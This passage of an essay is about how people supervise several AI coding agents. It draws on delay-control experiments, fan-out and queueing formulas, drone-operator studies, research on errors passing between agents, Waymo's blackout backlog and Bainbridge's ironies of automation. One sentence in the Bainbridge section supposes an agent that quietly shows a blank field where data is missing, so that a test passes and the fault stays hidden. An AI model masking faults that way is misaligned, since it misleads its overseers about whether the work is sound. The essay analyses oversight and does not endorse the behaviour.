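In the third turn, demand from the rest of the economy rose from 450 to 500 units and stayed there. The score was the average gap between what the factories could make and what they needed to make. The best possible score was 19, with the system back in balance five turns after the change. The players averaged 591, about 31 times the best possible score, or 432 without one disastrous game. The best player scored 78. Only four of the 49 players got the system back into balance within 36 turns. In a typical game, the player responded to the small rise in demand by expanding capacity from 500 units to more than 1,600, then ordered nothing for years while that capacity wore out.

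Sterman estimated how much weight each player gave to pending orders. In 27 games the estimate was zero or statistically indistinguishable from zero, and he concluded that most players ignored pending orders altogether. That conclusion is too strong, because a few dozen decisions may not be enough to detect a small weight. The relation between weights and scores is better evidence. Players who tried to close gaps aggressively scored worse, and those who gave more weight to pending orders scored better. Together, the two weights accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the scores.

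Delay was only half of the problem. It takes machines to make machines, so every order for new capital also increased the demand that the player was trying to meet. When Sterman simulated the average player's rule without this feedback, capacity rose to the new level quickly and without swings. Partly ignoring pending orders therefore did great harm, but only when orders also increased demand.

### The cold store

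Reichert and Dörner's cold-storage task has one control and one number to watch. The thermostat in a supermarket's cold store has broken down, and the participant has to hold the temperature at 4 °C by hand, using a control wheel marked from 0 to 200. The temperature responds to the wheel only after a delay, and participants have to discover which settings produce which temperatures. The version used in *Oh no, the forest is burning!* (Smith, Hermida and Güss, 2022) runs for 100 cycles of eight seconds, or about 13 minutes.

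Only about one person in five coped adequately in the original study. Güss and Dörner expected and found the same proportion in a new study across five countries, reported in *Cultural differences in dynamic decision-making strategies in a non-linear, time-delayed task* (2011). Participants in Germany and the United States adapted to the delay more often than those in Brazil, India and the Philippines, who swung between extremes more often. These differences remained after Güss and Dörner accounted for intelligence and computer experience, which suggests that people learn some of their habits for handling delay outside the laboratory.

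*Dynamic decision-making of airline pilots in low-fidelity simulation* (2020) describes four ways people handle a wheel that controls temperature after a delay. *Adaptors* watch how the temperature changes, wait before adjusting the wheel, and usually have the temperature under control within the first third of the task. *Cautious* participants constantly make small adjustments, often until the end, and never notice the delay. *Changers* begin with very high and very low settings, try a gentler approach about halfway through, and then start intervening again. *Oscillators* turn the wheel from one end to the other throughout.

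The margin example suggests why some of these styles work better than others. An adaptor waits, which brings *d* close to zero and makes fairly large corrections safe. A cautious participant has a small *k*, which is stable but slow. An oscillator has a large *k* and a long delay, which together produce growing swings, limited only by the ends of the wheel's scale. The match is loose because the wheel and the temperature do not have the simple relation the formula assumes.

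Pilots control delayed systems for a living, so the researchers expected more of them to adapt. Almost 30 per cent did, compared with one in five participants in other studies, and about 35 per cent were cautious but less successful. No comparison group did the task alongside the pilots, so the difference may not be due to professional experience. Even if it is, most of these pilots did not master a task with a single control.

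### Experiments that change the delay

We can't tell from any one of these three tasks how much damage the delay does, because all its players faced the same delay. Özgün and Barlas (2012), in *Effects of Delay, Nonlinearity and Feedback on the Overall Complexity*, compared games with and without a delay. They asked 24 engineering students to manage T-shirt production so that the company's stock reached a target and stayed there for a simulated 40 days. After two introductory games, eight students played games in which a production decision took two to eleven days to take effect. Another eight played games in which production responded abruptly at some settings and barely at others. For the last eight, a loop between sales and production pushed the stock further from the target whenever it was off target.

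Only the delay made the students' scores worse than in the simple game, and longer delays made them worse still. This held even after Özgün and Barlas subtracted the error that a perfect player would also have made. The loop may have done no harm because it almost disappeared once the stock was near the target. In Sterman's capital-investment game, the loop remained at the new level of demand, and players who ordered just enough to replace worn-out machines fell short again.

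An earlier experiment gave a different result. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989), MIT students adjusted production to keep a stock at its target while sales varied. Changing production also changed sales, and Diehl varied the strength and delay of this side effect. Stronger side effects made control worse, whether they raised or lowered sales, but delaying them by two or four periods made no measurable difference. Only nine people finished, too few to rule out a moderate effect. More importantly, Diehl delayed only the side effect. The stock still responded to production changes without the extra wait, so students had no reason to make the same correction twice. The two experiments are compatible if the harmful delay is the one between an action and its effect on the variable the person is trying to correct.

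Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, again varied the delay and the strength of the side effect, and compared people against simple decision rules. Özgün and Barlas cite the study as evidence that longer delays and stronger feedback both affect control. However, their list of studies in which delay did harm also includes Diehl's 1989 experiment, so it is not a reliable guide to what each study found.

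Late information can do the same damage as a late response. If the supervisor's corrections took effect at once but she always saw the margin as it had been forty minutes earlier, the equation for the error would be the same. Brehmer studied such delays with a fire-fighting microworld, in which the participant is a fire chief who watches a map of a forest and directs units that report where they are and what they are doing. When Brehmer and Allard delayed those reports, participants controlled the fires less well. They could have offset the delay by letting the units fight fires on their own initiative, since a unit beside a fire does not have to wait for news of it to reach headquarters. But participants with delayed reports did not delegate more than the others. Delegation might help a supervisor of AI agents for the same reason, although it has drawbacks.

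### Whether practice helps

Most of these players had only one attempt, and they might have improved with practice. In *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, Paich and Sterman (1992) gave 122 MIT students five attempts at running a simulated company launching a new product. Students set the price and target production capacity every quarter for ten simulated years. New capacity took a year to arrive on average. Sales grew quickly as buyers told their friends, then dropped once most people who wanted the product had it. The students had as much time as they liked, saw complete results after every decision, and earned bonus points towards their grades for higher profits.

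Paich and Sterman compared the students with a deliberately naive rule. It projected the latest sales growth forward, targeted half the market, allowed for unfilled orders, and charged 25 per cent above cost. Nothing in the rule accounted for the end of the boom, but it still made more money than the student in 492 of 565 games. The students improved from 13 per cent of the rule's profit in the first game to 63 per cent in the fifth, but their average profits did not rise between the fourth and fifth games.

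The five games differed in how strongly buyers influenced their friends and how soon the product wore out. Students did worst when word of mouth was fast and the product lasted a long time, conditions that make the boom sharper and the bust deeper. Practice did not make them any better at handling those conditions in particular. Over the five games, they relied less on current sales and more on a prior idea of the market's size, which they could take from earlier games. This suggests they had learned some numbers that happened to carry over between games, but little about why the market behaved as it did.

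The students' main mistake was reacting too weakly, which also differed somewhat from what beer-game players did. In the first game they tended to expect growing sales to fall back, and by the fifth they allowed for only a small part of the growth. As a result, they had too little capacity during the boom, and they cut it too slowly afterwards. One student let unfilled orders build up and kept raising the capacity target until it reached 5 million units a quarter, after orders had peaked at 2.7 million. Most of the new capacity arrived just as sales collapsed, and losses reached $475 million. A delay can therefore lead people to respond too late as well as too strongly, and someone who starts late may then overcorrect to catch up.

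People learn to manage some delays. In Sterman's example, inexperienced drinkers often have another drink before the last one has taken effect, but most learn to slow down because the consequences are unpleasant, arrive within hours and have an obvious cause. Supervisors can probably learn this way from an hour-long test run, but probably not from a fault that customers report six weeks after the supervisor approved the work. A display that lists pending corrections might make up for some of the missing experience, but Bois reports in *Decision Support Within Complex Systems* that attempts to reduce these errors have had mixed results.

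### Misjudging a backlog

Keeping track of pending corrections is one case of judging the size of a stock. *All models are wrong* (Sterman, 2002) lists stocks and flows, and time delays, among the ideas people must master to understand complex systems. Many educated adults have not mastered them. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman showed people a graph of how many customers entered and left a shop each minute. Nearly everyone could say when the most people entered, but fewer than half could say when the shop was fullest. A common mistake was to pick the moment when people were entering fastest, but the shop keeps filling until more people are leaving than entering.

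The supervisor's pile of unreviewed changes works the same way. Suppose she reviews nine changes an hour all day, while her agents' output rises in the morning and falls in the afternoon.

| Hour | Changes the agents finish | Changes she reviews | Waiting at the end of the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 | 11 | 9 | 15 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | 15 |
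| 7 | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| 8 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

The agents are busiest in the third hour, but the pile of waiting changes keeps growing for two more hours. If the supervisor judges the pile by how busy the agents look, she will relax in the fourth hour, when output starts to fall. By the end of the day, the agents are finishing a third as many changes as in the third hour, but as many changes are waiting as there were then.

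The backlog also lengthens the delay. With 15 changes waiting and nine reviews an hour, a new change waits an hour and forty minutes for her review. If that change is an agent's response to one of her corrections, she has to wait that much longer to find out whether the correction worked. As the delay grows, the share of an error that she can safely correct at each review shrinks. A supervisor who falls behind is therefore more likely to overcorrect, even if her habits do not change. Beer-game players were in the same position when their suppliers ran out of stock.

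### Repeated instructions, extra agents and swings in review

If supervisors of AI agents behave like the players in these experiments, they will often repeat or strengthen an instruction before the agent has finished responding to it. They would probably do this more when the tests take an hour than when they take a minute, and more when the supervisors check the screen often.

The harm from repeated instructions depends on their wording. If the supervisor tells the page agent twice to read the field "phone_number", the second instruction changes nothing, because it describes the result she wants. "Make the margin narrower" and "write more tests" ask for a change, so an agent that receives either of them twice may make the change twice. Every order in the beer game also asked for a change, since each one added beer. A supervisor who habitually describes the result she wants could therefore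 avoid much of the trouble that Sterman's players had.

Starting extra agents is more like ordering beer in the beer game. Suppose the supervisor has two agents on a job that needs four, and a new agent spends its first hour reading the code before it finishes anything. Every twenty minutes she notices that output is still too low and starts two more, so after an hour she has eight. Unlike a beer-game player, she can cancel, so the surplus should not last as long as the factories' unsold beer did. But stopping the agents will not remove the finished changes already waiting for her review.

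The delay in reviewing is longer and harder to see. A fault she lets through today may be discovered tomorrow, so when she becomes stricter, faults she approved under the old standard will keep appearing for a day. If she concludes from them that she is still too lenient, she will tighten further, until she is rejecting good work and the pile is growing. Then she will loosen, and those results will also take a day to appear. If the margin formula is a fair guide, a one-day delay should produce a cycle of roughly three to four days from strict to loose and back.

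Sterman gives a reason to doubt some of this. He thought it "not credible" that real managers forget what they have on order, and suspected that the problem in real markets is that each firm cannot see its competitors' pending orders. A supervisor can also scroll up and read what she told an agent. But she has to check three separate windows, and if a colleague is also instructing one of the agents, some pending corrections won't appear in any of them. The predictions should hold best where several people or programs instruct the same agents, and worst for one person with a short list of requests in front of her.

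Researchers could test for the misplaced blame at the same time. They would keep the agents' fault rate constant through the day, have programmers supervise the agents with either fast or slow tests, and afterwards ask each programmer to draw how the fault rate had changed. Beer-game players drew waves of demand that had never happened. If programmers with slow tests make the same mistake, they will draw a fault rate that was low in the morning and higher in the afternoon.

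## How many processes one person can supervise, and what dependence between them costs

While the supervisor in the running example waits an hour for test results, she has time to look after other agents. How many she can take on depends on how long each agent works well without her and how much of her time it then needs. Robotics researchers expressed this as a formula in the early 2000s. Real operators manage fewer machines than the formula predicts, partly because the machines have to wait for them. The formula also assumes that the machines don't depend on one another.

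### Fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define a robot's *neglect time* as the time it takes for its performance to drop below a level the user will accept once the user stops paying attention to it. Their example is a robot that travels in whatever direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Packing the trees more densely shortens its neglect time, but enlarging the field at the same density does not. The *interaction time* is the time the user needs to get the robot working properly again.

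A robot with neglect time NT and interaction time IT takes up IT/(NT + IT) of its user's time. The number of such robots that one person can run, the *fan-out* (FO), is the inverse of that share:

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a coding agent works acceptably for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of its supervisor's attention. Each such agent takes up a fifth of her time, so she can run five. While one agent works for its 12 minutes, she spends three minutes on each of the other four, then returns to the first just as it needs attention again.

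Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use the same idea to work out what a person can do with the time a robot leaves free, including running more robots. Olsen and Goodrich describe an earlier experiment by Crandall in which people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot by remote control. When the robot handled more of the driving, they did many more sums and drove slightly better.

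A longer neglect time is not always better. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can run unattended for longer simply by moving more slowly. A robot that takes its orders in formal logic might also run unattended for a long time, but writing the orders could take up all the time the user gained. Similarly, an AI agent that works for an hour on a brief that took forty minutes to write has a fan-out of 60/40 + 1, or 2.5, half that of the agent that needs help every 12 minutes.

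Apparent progress can also mislead, since a robot that is closing fast on its target may be driving into a dead end. AI agents are harder to judge than a robot that stops at a tree, because they can go on producing plausible code long after a wrong turn. The agent's neglect time ended at the wrong turn, and the supervisor has to guess when that was. When Olsen and Goodrich tried to measure neglect time, they found that users who don't trust a robot step in sooner, so the figure depends partly on the user.

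You can measure fan-out directly by adding robots until the team stops getting more done, or by giving someone more robots than she can use and counting how many are working at a typical moment. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, then use the result to solve the formula for interaction effort, much of which is thinking that can't be timed directly. Both measurements can come out low for reasons unrelated to the user. If there are only two targets, a third robot has nothing to do, and robots that start in the same corner get in each other's way.

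Olsen and Goodrich also expected each interaction to take more effort as people took on more robots, because they would have to remember what each one was doing. If so, estimating how many agents someone can run from the time she needs with one will give too high a number.

### Waiting in a queue and waiting to be noticed

In the five-agent example nobody ever waits, because each agent needs help exactly when the supervisor is free. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

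FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each agent waits three minutes before the supervisor attends to it, the fan-out is 12/(3 + 3) + 1, so one person can supervise three agents instead of five.

An agent may wait in a queue because the supervisor is busy with another one, or it may wait because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. After she turns to it, she still has to recall what it was doing and what she last told it. Cummings and Mitchell count this recovery as part of interaction time. They wanted to measure it separately but couldn't, because their software could record when a person selected an aircraft but not when the person understood its situation.

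The formula treats both sorts of waiting alike, which is questionable. Supervisory capacity is wasted when an agent stands idle because the supervisor hasn't noticed it and she is doing nothing else. But if she is busy helping another agent, her time is fully used, and the formula in effect counts the same three minutes twice. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a cautious upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

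Waiting time also depends on how many agents there are, so it can't be a fixed number that one looks up in advance. Suppose that an agent's spells of independent work still average 12 minutes and the supervisor's attention still averages three, but both vary at random. (The figures below use the exponential distribution that queueing theory often assumes, and the standard model of several machines sharing one repairer.)

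| Agents | Share of her time spent on them | Average wait for her, in minutes | Agents working at a typical moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 38% | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 55% | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 69% | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 88% | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 97% | 9.8 | 3.9 |

With five agents, she has nothing to do for a fifth of the time, although the simple formula predicts that they would keep her fully occupied. The agents still wait almost four minutes for her on average. Both happen because sometimes none of them needs her and sometimes three do at once. However many agents she starts, no more than four can be working on average, since she takes three minutes to restart each one and it then runs for 12. Going from five agents to six adds only a third of an agent's work and makes every agent wait longer. The table also overstates how well she would do, because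 it assumes that she notices every request immediately.

### What happened with four drones

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits with 12 people, most of them reserve-officer trainees or serving military personnel. Each supervised four simulated drones that flew themselves along planned routes to attack air defences on a timetable. The operators changed routes and timings when something unexpected came up and, in most versions, gave the commands to arm and fire. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes and one with 13.

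Each operator had one of four kinds of help, with three operators per kind. The simplest was a table of times and targets. The second showed the same information as a timeline, and the third also highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. The most automated version armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, which is called *management by exception*.

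People took an average of 81.5 seconds to send a solution to a drone in difficulty after selecting it. Time lost in queues averaged 35 seconds, and time lost because nobody had noticed a problem averaged 264. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the harder session's waits into the formula, the predicted capacity fell by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the kind of help. The 36 per cent drop was for management by exception, which in principle should reduce queueing, but drones still lost time because people did not notice that they needed help.

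In the harder session, operators whose display recommended schedule changes struggled most. They spent their spare moments trying to smooth out future busy periods while neglecting drones that needed immediate attention, much like Dörner and Güss's firefighter, who dealt with one fire while two others spread. Each recommendation addressed only one scheduling clash, and following it sometimes created another later.

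The comparison between displays is weak because only three people used each one. The comparison between unnoticed problems and queues includes all 12 people and shows a much larger gap, but the measurement may exaggerate that gap. The software counted people as unaware whenever a drone needed attention and they were doing nothing, even if they were thinking about what to do. An AI agent that stops to ask a question can send a notification, but one that misunderstands its task and carries on sends nothing, so the supervisor has to notice the problem unaided, as these operators did.

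### How many is too many

In earlier simulations summarised by Cummings and Mitchell, one operator controlled from one to 12 aircraft, or from one to eight ground vehicles. The range is wide because the vehicles differed in how much they could do alone. In one of the studies they cite, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness, meaning people's understanding of what was happening and what would happen next, were significantly worse with 16. The missiles flew themselves and needed only an occasional new target, so each could be left alone for a long time (a long neglect time). The result therefore doesn't show that people can supervise 12 processes that need attention more often.

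How busy the operator is may be a more useful guide than the number of machines. Cummings and Mitchell report that in several studies people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the queueing table, a supervisor is just below that level with four agents and well above it with five. Those studies involved missiles and aircraft, where a late response often meant a missed target. If a programmer's agents can safely stand idle for an hour, she could be busy for 90 per cent of the day and the only harm would be delay, unless she also starts to rush her reviews.

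Adding even a second machine makes supervision harder. In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave 12 students two kinds of automated assistant, one that recommended which unmanned vehicle to send on a job and one that kept a ship on its path. The students handled the same number of tasks either with one assistant at a time or with two running together. With two together, their workload score rose from 39.8 to 48.3 and their situation-awareness score fell from 25.0 to 16.6. Awareness was lower when the two assistants did different jobs (15.1) than when they did the same job (18.2).

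Since the amount of work was the same, the difference came from having to divide attention. But both scores are the students' own ratings, and the awareness questionnaire overlaps with workload because it asks partly about demands on attention. Xu and colleagues did not report whether students made more mistakes with two assistants in this experiment. The finding about different jobs matters for the running example, whose three agents all do different work.

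People who write about running AI agents give numbers in the same range, based on experience. In *Your parallel Agent limit*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) puts his own limit at three or four agents. He finds two agents on unfamiliar design problems more tiring than four on well-defined jobs. He thinks a clear brief raises the limit because he has to return to the agent less often, which in the formula means a longer neglect time. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) suggests that oversight is possible for "perhaps fewer than ten" agents and wants large swarms outlawed. He gives no measurement to support that number, which would depend on what the agents were doing.

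### When the processes affect one another

The four drones were independent by design, so rerouting one did not change what the others had to do. Coding agents that share a database depend on each other, which changes every quantity in the fan-out formula. The page agent in the running example could perhaps have worked alone all morning, but its neglect time ended at 10:00 when the database agent renamed a field. Interaction time also grows, because the supervisor has to read two agents' work to repair one fault. If the page agent can't continue until she has sorted out the database, it has to wait for that repair as well as its own.

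Michael Lewis, who studies how people control teams of robots, classifies commands by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots. Giving a whole group one area to search takes *constant* effort, whether there are five robots or fifty. If each robot has its own job and needs its own instructions, effort is *proportional* to the number of robots, as fan-out assumes. If robots have to act together, as when two of them push the same box, the operator must also coordinate their movements, and effort can grow *faster than proportionally*.

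A supervisor of coding agents gives all these kinds of command. She can tell every agent to stop work at noon with one message, but reviewing what they have written takes time for each agent. When she chooses a name for a field that several agents use, she has to consider how it affects each of them, and perhaps how their requests conflict.

Jijun Wang and Lewis extended the neglect-time approach to measure *coordination demand*, the attention that goes into fitting robots' actions together. They varied how close robots had to be to do a joint task, and in another condition they had a program coordinate the robots within small groups. Automating the coordination lowered the demand on the operator and improved the team's performance. Fan-out depends only on how each robot runs by itself, so it would not reflect such a gain.

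The number of possible conflicts grows quickly. Among *n* agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three agents have three pairs that could conflict and ten have 45. Suppose again that each agent needs three minutes of attention in every 15, and that each pair needs a further *c* minutes in the same period for checking that the two agents' work fits together. The supervisor can cope as long as

3n + c × n(n − 1)/2 ≤ 15

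The table compares these agents with much better ones that need only half a minute of attention in every 15.

| Minutes per pair (*c*) | Most agents she can run if each needs 3 minutes | Most agents she can run if each needs half a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

A supervisor can run six times as many independent agents if each one needs a sixth of the attention. But if she also has to spend half a minute reconciling each pair of agents, the same improvement only takes her from four agents to seven. As agents get better at working alone, reconciling them takes up a growing share of her time and may eventually become the main limit on how many she can run.

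These figures are invented, and the worst case is that every pair needs checking, as assumed here. If each agent's work were linked to that of only two others, in a ring, there would be as many links as agents. At a minute per link, she could then run ten of the better agents instead of five. The number she can run depends on the number of links, which depends on how the work is divided.

### How errors pass from one AI agent to another

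When one agent builds on another's output, it may also build on the other agent's mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces failed runs of agent systems back to the point where the error entered. The first visible symptom appeared a median of five recorded steps later. In 85 of the 95 runs, the error crossed from one part of the system to another, for example from an agent's notes into a message. Most commonly, an agent formed a false belief about the task and sent it to another agent, which acted on it.

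In one collection of runs, invented facts surfaced after a median of five steps and misread observations after 8.5, though the second figure comes from only ten cases. Because all 95 runs had failed, the study can't show how often agents catch another agent's error before it does harm. Its results do fit the prediction that supervisors will blame the wrong agent, since the cause is usually several steps back and often in another agent's work.

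Of 29 runs by Magentic-One, a system in which an *orchestrator* agent assigns work to other agents, 90 per cent contained evidence against the error that no agent used. The system detected a problem in 41 per cent of the runs, mostly because the orchestrator logged that agents were stuck in a loop, but didn't respond effectively.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried to predict how far an error will spread. They planted errors in six kinds of agent workflow and compared each run with one on the same task without the planted error. From these pairs they estimated how much of a change in an agent's input shows up in its output. They then multiplied the estimates along each path through the workflow and added the results.

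For example, if three agents in a row each pass on 80 per cent of an error, about half of it reaches the end (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). If the same error enters two such chains and another agent merges their results without checking, the two halves add up to roughly the original error. The full model tracks several types of error, such as false facts and irrelevance, so each agent has a small table of numbers like those in Funke's equations.

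The model's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the spread that Yu and colleagues measured, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the result directly. Yu and colleagues also used the model to choose which agent should receive extra evidence from a document search. This raised accuracy by 19 percentage points over runs with no search, but the models had to process 16 per cent more text. Some of that gain would probably have occurred whichever agent received the search results. The main tests used question-answering tasks, where agents pass errors along in messages, so the findings may not apply to agents that change each other's files.

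*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four ways of organising a team, in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. In two much-repeated figures on error spread, it reported that teams of agents working separately "amplified" errors 17.2 times, while teams with an orchestrator did so 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the records of each run, of how much extra computing work came from coordination failures. They don't mean that the teams made 17 times or four times as many mistakes.

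Teams failed their tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Across the six tests, separate agents succeeded 37.0 per cent of the time, against 46.6 per cent for one agent. Once Kim and colleagues allowed for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the amplification figure no longer predicted how well a team did.

The 17.2 figure is also an odd measure of errors passing between agents, because the separate agents never exchanged messages. A final step joined their answers without comparing them, so the figure reflects the lack of a check at the end more than errors spreading between agents.

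The type of task mattered more. On financial analysis, where agents could research different documents at the same time, teams with an orchestrator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. All the agents ran on 2025 models, and each team had the same amount of computing as the single agent, so newer agents with more computing might lose less. Still, the contrast between the two tasks fits the arithmetic of pairs, by which adding agents helps when their parts of the job rarely depend on each other.

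Cemri and colleagues (2025) classified the ways teams of agents fail. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the later version of their classification sorts 1,642 runs from seven agent frameworks into 14 kinds of failure. An earlier version covered just over 200 runs. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it attributed 36.9 per cent of failures to agents working at cross-purposes, 41.8 per cent to poor specification of tasks and roles, and 21.3 per cent to poor checking.

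The shares show that coordination is a large source of failure, but they come from older models and don't measure how often one agent's error spreads to another. In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues argued that better models would not be enough, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if its structure is flawed. Better models may well have reduced some of the 14 kinds of failure since then, but a capable agent can still act on another agent's outdated description of a shared database.

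### When one cause stops everything

Dependence can also come from outside the team. An expired password or an overloaded server may stop every agent at once, even if their tasks are unrelated. The supervisor then can't reliably estimate from her average workload how long the agents will wait.

Suppose one person supervises ten agents and each needs three minutes of help an hour, for a total of 30 minutes of work. If the requests come six minutes apart, no agent waits. If one cause stops all ten agents at once, she still does 30 minutes of work, but the average wait is 13.5 minutes and the last agent waits 27.

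On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Their requests came in a "concentrated spike", a backlog built up, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer.

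During the power cut, Waymo detected dark traffic signals from about noon, but its cars had no notable difficulty for the first few hours, according to its filing to California's Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026). Requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

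Some reports treat the number of stops as the number of cars. The local transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which can't be right if only 829 were there. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that about 800 cars entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once. The company also says the count includes cars held up by traffic, not just those that stopped at dark signals.

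Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The assistants answer requests from any car in the fleet rather than watching a set of cars, so this ratio isn't a fan-out in Olsen and Goodrich's sense. Calculating how many cars they could serve would require knowing how often cars send requests and how long each request takes to answer. A US senator wrote to seven companies with self-driving vehicles, and none disclosed how often its remote staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

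The public figures still show how an average could have misled Waymo. If most of the 7,000 crossings took place between noon and 5:55 pm, there were about 20 a minute. If every crossing had led to a request and each answer had taken two minutes, which is only a guess, a steady flow of requests would have kept about 40 assistants busy. Seventy would have seemed enough, even though they also helped cars in other cities. But the requests came unevenly, and the cars were designed to stay where they were until someone replied.

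The backlog probably also made itself worse, because waiting cars added to the congestion that Waymo gives as one reason other cars stopped. Some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free particular cars in a particular order. A first-come, first-served queue would ignore that order, and it is difficult to follow if remote assistance handles every car as a separate case.

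The city's emergency services depended on Waymo and had to wait too. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one caller was on hold for 53 minutes. SFCTA says that a Waymo vehicle delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and that at least 63 cars had to be retrieved by hand.

Waymo set up the confirmation requests early on as a precaution, and says they worked during smaller outages. If each request takes a minute to answer, a few dozen cars add little work, but when one blackout affected hundreds of cars, they sent more requests than the staff could answer promptly.

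Waymo's remedies mostly address the shared cause. An alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a whole district as without power. A Waymo director told ABC7 News that in a broad outage the company can inform the fleet directly, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). In Lewis's terms, Waymo swapped a task whose effort grew with the number of cars for one whose effort is constant.

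If ten coding agents stop because the same password has expired, their supervisor could restart them all by renewing it once, but only if she realises that they stopped for the same reason. If she opens the ten requests in turn and treats each as a separate fault, she may work through several before she notices. If she sends one instruction to all the agents instead of answering each separately, any mistake in it also reaches all of them at once.

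## Why watching and approving wears attention down

The fan-out formula counts the minutes a supervisor spends on each agent, so three minutes of skimming count the same as three minutes of careful reading. The quality of her attention matters because supervising agents requires much less action than the microworlds did. A beer-game player placed an order every week, and participants in the cold store had a wheel in front of them throughout. The supervisor in the running example may give one instruction at 10:00 and then spend an hour reading progress notes and clicking "approve".

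Acting on a system gives people practice at controlling it that watching does not. Like the observers in Funke's SINUS experiment, the supervisor may understand the system well and still handle it poorly when she has to repair the database herself. Watching is also easy to put off, because an agent carries on whether or not she is looking, and usually nothing goes wrong when she looks away.

### Bainbridge's ironies

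Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in process plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator is usually left to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target, as many people did in the cold store. Bainbridge thought that operators who only monitor especially lose their sense of how large a correction to make and when. Experts who have spent months watching may therefore perform like beginners when they take over. If the process then behaves oddly, they can't easily tell whether they are seeing the original fault or the effect of their own correction. They also take over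 when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm must act without that feel. A programmer who has spent an hour on other work when the page agent asks for help is in a similar position.

Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't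 check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is too big to contain. A coding agent could do the same if it found the "phone" field missing and made the page show a blank instead. The page would load and the test might pass, so nobody would look for the cause.

Bainbridge concluded that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. She suggested letting them run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that wasn't feasible.

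Bainbridge argues from other people's studies and doesn't measure how fast skills fade. Some of her argument applies only loosely to software. She saw less of a problem where a system is easy to shut down, and a programmer can pause a coding agent while deciding what to do, which a pilot can't do with an aircraft. But pausing the agents after the rename wouldn't fix the pages that customers were trying to use. The half-hour limit is also a poor guide, because it comes from displays on which almost nothing happens. An agent's log is full of events, and supervising it is hard because nearly all of them are harmless.

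### Missed failures and slow takeovers

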